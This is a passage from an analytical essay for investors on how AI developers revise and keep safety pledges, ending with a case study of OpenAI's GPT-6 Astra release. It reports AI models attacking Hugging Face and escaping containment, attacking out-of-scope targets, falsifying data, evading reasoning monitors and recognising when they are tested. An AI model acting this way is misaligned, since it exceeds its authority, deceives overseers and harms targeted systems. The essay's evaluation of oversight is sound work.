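One of the less noticed additions limits the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. If Anthropic relies largely on that argument to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves.

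Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the risk reports cover some models used only inside the company. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

But a report only gives people information about a release that a pause would prevent. In its first risk report, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms where its bioweapon filters were off. The old pledge had a similar weakness, because it also depended on Anthropic noticing the danger.

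Other changes attracted less attention. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible noncompliance. In version 3.0, it promised quarterly updates to the board and said only that it "may provide public notice" of confirmed cases that involve a material safety risk. Risk reports must now describe noteworthy departures from earlier practice, which partly makes up for the loss. An investor can still ask for the board updates and for the roughly annual third-party compliance review promised in both versions.

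Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance the unredacted risk reports, partly so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Since July, Version 3.4 has required Anthropic to show the full text to only 200 employees, about 4 percent of its workforce in September. The rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that some of the material is highly sensitive and that the company is growing. Both are true, but a growing company also needs more people to check its reports.

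Anthropic has also strengthened the policy in places. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026, so anyone who quotes it should give the version number.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which published the first such framework, is one of several companies that have loosened theirs. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One of its reviewers notes that OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust requirements according to what competitors do. The same reviewer says Google DeepMind has effectively voided pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework and Meta has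 moved backwards too.

Meta used to state plainly in its framework that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta published a new framework in April 2026. According to the institute's reviewers, it gives the board no power over release decisions.

A count of policies can hide this kind of change. In December 2025, *Common Elements* listed all four companies among the eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI had added its clause about competitors eight months earlier, but a table that records only whether a condition exists does not show exceptions to it.

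Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk. The institute's reviewers think a pause pledge should be unilateral, which is a policy judgement that someone who accepts Anthropic's argument about competition will disagree with. But anyone can check the changes themselves by comparing the old and new versions.

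When four rivals loosen the same promise, the change is poor evidence for choosing between them but better evidence about voluntary promises in general. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support having the option to slow or pause development, but the institute notes that their proposals would take effect only if developers in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms.

### How often do companies keep voluntary promises?

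*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined promises that 16 companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. It scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

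The scores measure whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its promises, not whether it kept them. Developers rarely disclose their security measures, so the 11 companies may have protected their models despite those zeros. The scores are still useful to someone who has to rely on public material.

Promises to publish are easier to check. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Common Elements*. Most signatories had accepted a deadline of February 2025, so many were at least ten months late or had dropped their plans to publish. xAI published a draft that February and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't release it until 20 August.

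### Late and missing system cards

Promises about system cards are the easiest for an outsider to check, because both the launch and the card have dates. Three releases in 2025 caused most of the argument about these promises.

| Release | What the company published | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | A model card on 16 April | Google called the first release experimental |
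| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April | No system card | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July | A model card on 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

In the White House commitments, developers promised reports on all new *significant* public releases, which leaves each company to decide which releases are significant. Google's explanation is weak, because the public could use the experimental model from the first day. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with this release, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible, since GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model, though many developers built products on it.

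xAI's case is different because the tests had reportedly taken place. If so, the six-week wait suggests that nobody there had the job of getting the card out. An investor could ask who writes the card, when that person receives the test results, and whether a launch can go ahead without it.

Anthropic says it publishes a system card or an addendum with each new model family. This practice is clear, but an upgrade within a family can matter more than a new family name, so an investor would want to know how the company handles upgrades.

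### When a promise becomes a duty

Since January 2026, some of these promises have had legal force in California. Senate Bill 53 binds large developers to their own published frameworks. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. A three-week delay like Google's could now be a violation. However, the law does not count sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it as deployment, and a company might argue that an experimental release fits this exception.

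Anthropic has responded by keeping two documents. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with the California law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause pledge, remains voluntary. The compliance framework also covers risks that the voluntary policy leaves out, including cyberattacks, and defines a systemic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. An investor who reads only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy will miss the promises in the compliance framework, which a court could enforce.

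The European Union's code of practice is voluntary too, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This requirement addresses a weakness found by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who reported that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers.

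Once a company can be penalized for breaking the promises in its safety framework, any precise promise it leaves in the framework becomes more credible. But a company that fears penalties may also cut promises it intended to keep. If a framework becomes vaguer just before a law takes effect, the cause may be legal caution rather than a weaker safety team. An investor can find out by asking whether the internal procedure changed too.

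Other laws apply to false claims wherever a company makes them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that mislead customers about something that affects their choices, and investors can sue over material falsehoods. Courts usually treat a line such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do" as sales talk, but "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" is a factual claim.

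Public accusations under these laws need careful handling. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also work alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Even on OpenAI's account, the framework contained a rule that careful readers could not apply with certainty, which is a fault, though a less serious one than ignoring the framework.

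On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and one covering the whole industry reveals little about any single company. Investors can ask each developer which of its public claims the agency has asked about.

### A test for revisions

Companies should revise their safety policies as they learn, so penalizing every change would reward companies that keep bad policies. Outsiders can judge a revision by when it came, whether the company explained it in advance, whether an equivalent safeguard replaced the old one, and whether anyone outside the company could comment first. The table applies these criteria to three of Anthropic's revisions, because its change log makes the comparison possible.

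| Revision | Timing | Reasons | Equivalent safeguard | Outside comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider theft excluded, May 2025 | Eight days before the first model under the standard | Published with the change | None listed | None mentioned |
| Pause pledge dropped, February 2026 | Before the higher levels applied, according to Anthropic | Detailed, and published the same day | Partial | Mostly afterwards |
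| Threshold for automated research redefined, July 2026 | One week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models | Published with the change | The same steps follow if a model crosses it | METR had criticised an earlier assessment |

None of the three came with advance public notice. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to publish a new policy only by the day it takes effect. Giving a month's notice would be a very small burden in ordinary cases, and Anthropic could keep an exception for emergencies.

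The July revision is the hardest to judge. Anthropic decided that its threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress in AI stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It said the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which had proved difficult to define. The change could have come from a careful company improving a vague definition before using it, or from a company moving the threshold to avoid crossing it. METR later thought the models might have crossed even the revised threshold.

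Anthropic could have settled much of this doubt by assessing the same models under both definitions and publishing both results. The timing of the change would hardly matter if the models had stayed below both thresholds, and if they had crossed only the old one, readers would know what the revision had allowed.

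## How can immature practice be told from sound optimism?

Two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's "safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives reasons for this belief, but a company that had barely tested its model could have made the same claim. Outsiders therefore need a way to recognise sound optimism, where the company gives reasons they can check and states what would make it give up its confidence.

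An ambitious goal is poor evidence of whether a company is immature or soundly optimistic. A careful company might attempt something very ambitious, such as selling a model that can find unknown security flaws while keeping criminals from using it for that, and much easier goals might still defeat a careless company. The company's grounds for expecting to succeed matter more. Investors should judge those grounds by what the company knew when it decided to go ahead, because a poor argument can still lead to a true conclusion, as METR thought had happened in Anthropic's first risk report.

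Investors should also ask whether the company would notice if its safeguards failed. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week later. A company can have good reasons to trust its safeguards and still lack the monitoring to detect when they fail.

### The case for optimism

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built its first test in which a model works on extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, went for the forbidden target in about half of the runs. However, the attack happened during internal testing, so it supports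 learning from experience more than it supports gradual release.

Optimists also think that young companies should not have to copy the paperwork of older industries. US vice-president JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He was talking about laws, but the argument also applies to a company's own procedures. Airline checklists are based on decades of known failures, and a two-year-old AI developer that wrote equally long ones would mostly be guessing. Even SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may reflect a young field.

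A company with fewer fixed procedures can also correct itself faster. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because it found that early versions of its model could infer part of the answer from a label in the test's software. A company that had promised a regulator it would run the same tests every year might still be using that one.

The damage so far has also been limited. Hugging Face lost some private code, but nobody died. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who fears that AI will kill everyone, considers the risk from current models low. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice problems and adapt.

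### The case against

Critics reply that people can learn from a failure only if they recover from it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers will not get a second attempt at controlling a system much smarter than people. Stelling and colleagues add that advanced models might conceal dangerous abilities or get around restrictions. If they did, companies would draw the wrong conclusions even from the tests they survive.

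Much of the disagreement is about whether large failures would resemble the small ones that come first. Gradual release should provide warnings if a model that could cause a catastrophe would first misbehave in small, visible ways. But such a model might instead behave well until it could succeed, in which case years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. Nobody knows which is true of future models, but if a model often recognises when it is being tested, it is harder to dismiss the possibility that it is behaving well only for now.

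Competition also favours the most confident companies. Suppose a new kind of model needs 12 months of safety work, and five developers estimate 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. Their average is right and all are honest, but the developer that guessed 6 months will launch first, with half the work undone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Investors and customers then hear most about the developer that most underestimated the work.

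Confidence that a model is ready can be worth a lot of money to its developer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI clearly had a lot to gain from being ready, though the timing does not prove that it hurried.

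The optimists are more persuasive than the critics about failures that a company can detect and repair, such as a model deleting the wrong file, but less persuasive about stolen models, biological weapons and loss of control. An investor should therefore find out which kind of failure a company is confident about. A company that defends early release as a way to learn should be able to show what it learned and what it changed as a result.

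### Six tests of a confident claim

An investor can start by asking for a prediction that could fail, such as "Fewer than one customer task in 10,000 will involve a serious unauthorised action in the first three months." The company would need adequate monitoring to find out whether this was true. "We expect the model to be safe" is too vague to test because it is compatible with almost any outcome. Companies may avoid publishing specific predictions for legal reasons, but they can still show them to an investor in confidence.

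Before seeing the results, a sound company also writes down what would make it stop. A useful condition includes a number, who will measure it and what happens next. Otherwise, people who have worked on a launch for a year will find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

The company then needs a margin for error. Suppose it will launch only if attackers get past its safeguards in less than 5 percent of attempts, and testers succeed in 4 attempts out of 100. That result is under the limit, but the true rate could easily be nearly 10 percent. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the limit, the company could allow at most one success in 100 attempts. Stelling and colleagues also recommend margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

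An investor can judge whether a company's confidence is justified by checking its earlier forecasts. If a company said it was 90 percent sure of each of ten separate things and only six happened, it was probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 1 percent of the time. The investor needs all the forecasts, including those that proved wrong.

Somebody must also have the authority to say no to a release, and investors can't tell whether that authority is real until someone uses it. The people who build a product usually believe in it, which helps them build it well but makes them poor judges of whether to delay it.

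Safeguards should become stronger as models become more capable. If a successful misuse of the new model would do three times as much damage, the company must cut the number of successful misuses by two-thirds to keep the expected harm the same. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each level of measured danger with a required level of measured protection. If the company can't achieve that protection, it should pause.

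These tests also help distinguish a young company from a careless one. A company founded last year can't have a long forecasting record, and its head of safety may not have faced a difficult launch. But it can write down its predictions, limits and margins, and being young doesn't justify refusing to. A company could still pass by choosing easy predictions and distant limits, so the investor should ask an outside evaluator whether the predictions and limits are demanding.

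### Comparing a forecast with similar projects

Confident companies are often wrong about how long work will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People picture how their own project should go and neglect how similar projects went. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, they expected to take 34 days but took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted.

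Reference-class forecasting corrects for this by comparing the estimates for similar projects with their results and adjusting the new estimate accordingly. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, helped write British guidance on the method in 2004. For a railway, the guidance recommended adding 40 percent to the budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

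An investor could use a developer's past delays to forecast when a new safeguard will be ready. Suppose a developer promises a new monitoring system in four months and plans to launch its next model in five. Its last eight safeguards took 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.0 times as long as planned. The median is 1.5, so the investor should expect the system in about six months. If the system overran by as much as each earlier project did, it would be ready by launch in only two of the eight cases. The developer might reply that it has since doubled the team, which would be a good reason to adjust the forecast if projects after the expansion had gone faster.

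When a developer has a short record, investors can also look at how well other developers have kept their promises. xAI promised a revised safety framework within three months and took about six. OpenAI made repairs after its containment failures, but agents got out again in July and in September. Two failures are too few to calculate a rate, but an investor should not assume that the next repair will work. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, which is blunter than filtering their connections but probably more reliable.

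The method can't estimate the probability of catastrophe, because there are no comparable catastrophes to count. People can also disagree about which projects are similar, so the investor should choose the comparison projects before seeing which choice favours the company.

### Two companies with the same confidence

Two hypothetical developers, Calder AI and Tarn AI, each tell investors they are "confident our next model will be safe to release in June". Both models will be able to run a customer's software without supervision. An investor asks both companies the same questions.

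| Question | Calder AI | Tarn AI |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that you were wrong? | More than one serious unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks in the first month | "Our users would tell us" |
| What would make you stop? | If outside testers break the safeguards within 40 hours of work, the launch moves to September | "Seeing something alarming" |
| How much room for error is there? | The limit is half the rate that safety staff consider tolerable, and the schedule has six spare weeks | Testing ends two days before launch |
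| How good were your earlier forecasts? | Six of nine came true, and schedules are now 50 percent longer | Nobody wrote any down |
| Who has said no? | The head of security delayed a launch by five weeks last year | The chief executive decides, and has never needed to |
| What changes for a more capable model? | Staff must monitor every task in which it runs code | Nothing, because the current safeguards "have worked well" |

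Tarn has no failed forecasts only because it wrote none down, and it would sound just as confident if its safeguards were poor. A hurried investor might still prefer it to Calder, because Calder has made three wrong forecasts and delayed a launch, while Tarn has no failures on record.

Tarn's model could still turn out to be safer, perhaps because it is less capable. But the answers suggest that Calder would probably discover a problem through its own measurements, while Tarn would probably learn of it from a customer complaint.

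The investor could give Tarn a month to write down its limits. If its staff come back with numbers and an argument about whether they are strict enough, Tarn may simply be inexperienced. If the chief executive objects that limits would only restrict the company, the problem is something other than inexperience.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet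 meet stricter security requirements. It concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and began the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI considered two dangers, that criminals would use Astra and that Astra would attack something on its own. It addressed criminal use by training Astra to refuse more requests, screening conversations and limiting access to the most advanced abilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To prevent Astra from attacking on its own, OpenAI relied mainly on training it to stay within its instructions and added a monitor that can stop a task.

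OpenAI does well at recognising the danger. It accepted the Critical label after its own experts watched Astra build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have disputed it, because Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI also expanded its safeguards as the model developed. It encrypted Astra's stored versions, required staff to test the model's alignment before wider internal use, and extended its monitoring to customers as well as its own staff. OpenAI admits that the customer monitor may miss misbehaviour or react only after harm has occurred.

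OpenAI also made a forecast that could prove wrong, though it did not present this as a promise. It replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra to predict how the model would behave inside the company. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or about one in 1,600, less than half the number for GPT-5.6 Sol. An investor could now ask how often the same monitor has flagged Astra in real internal use.

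OpenAI's earlier capability forecasts were reasonable. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and in July it began treating one as High. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI decides when to apply the label and can make such a forecast come true. Its record on containing its models is much worse than its record on forecasting their capabilities.

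Several outside organisations tested Astra before the release, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The system card summarises their results.

| Evaluator | Main result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly barred internet use | Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation |
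| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing lasted three days, and at the highest setting Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples |
| Irregular | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | The exercise measured ability, not willingness to misbehave |
| SecureBio | Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, against 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | The requests it answered could vary in how dangerous they were |

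Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was much more confident. It called the model the company's most aligned and said that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases on the test inspired by Hugging Face. That may be true of the test, but the rate in the institute's simulation was 12 percent, and OpenAI warns in the system card that its own test covers only two planted targets.

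The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also less clear than OpenAI's announcement suggests. For what appears to be the same test, OpenAI puts Sol's rate at 48 percent in the announcement, 56 percent in its post of 1 September and 55.4 percent in the system card. The institute's part of the system card contains no figure for Sol on the hacking exercises, so readers can't tell whether Astra did better on them than its predecessor.

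OpenAI's condition for stopping is the weakest part of its case. Monitors, which look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning, had become less reliable with Astra. OpenAI disclosed this as one of the seven main points of its *Safety overview* (2026). It went ahead with Astra because it believed the model was better behaved than its predecessor. In the system card, OpenAI said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not publish the limit.

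The next release showed why the number matters. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. An outsider can't tell whether the new model stayed within the limit, OpenAI found the new evidence it wanted, or nobody applied the condition.

OpenAI also had little margin for error. Apollo had only three days for testing, and the UK institute did not finish its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving when it works as an agent. OpenAI could have waited a few weeks for those tests and then released the model to the same limited group of customers.

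Outsiders can see little of how OpenAI decided to release GPT-6. Its Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leaders agreed, using an internal report that is public only in summary. OpenAI says the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold some of it, but an investor could still ask whether anyone in the group disagreed, what conditions it set, and how much risk the leaders thought they were accepting. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, so someone there could stop a release, but this doesn't show that anyone argued for delaying GPT-6.

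On this evidence, OpenAI's confidence was much better supported than Tarn's, because OpenAI measured the danger, strengthened its safeguards and published results that weakened its case. Its confidence still falls short of sound optimism, because outsiders can't check the condition under which the company would have stopped.

### The cost of each mistake

An investor can be wrong by rejecting a sound young company or by funding a weak one. Suppose an investor expects to gain $200 million from a developer with a sound safety process and to lose $50 million on one with a weak process. Funding the developer is then profitable on average if the chance of a weak process is below 80 percent. Suppose also that a sound developer would bring everyone else $1 billion of benefits and a weak one would do them $10 billion of harm. The public would then be worse off on average with the investment if the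 chance of a weak process were above about 9 percent. If both agree that the chance is 30 percent, funding the developer is in the investor's interest but not the public's.

Rejecting a sound company also harms the public if its money and staff go to a less careful rival. If investors reject Calder because of its three wrong forecasts, other developers will learn not to write their forecasts down.

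Investors can often reduce both risks by investing in stages. They could give Tarn enough money to build its monitoring, then hold back the rest until it has set limits and met them. This is harder with a company that has many willing investors, or with one that will run out of cash next month.

The public has fewer chances than an investor to correct a mistake. A company can withdraw a product, but it can't recall a stolen model or undo an attack carried out with it. An investor can therefore reasonably fund a company on evidence that would not justify letting it release its most dangerous model.
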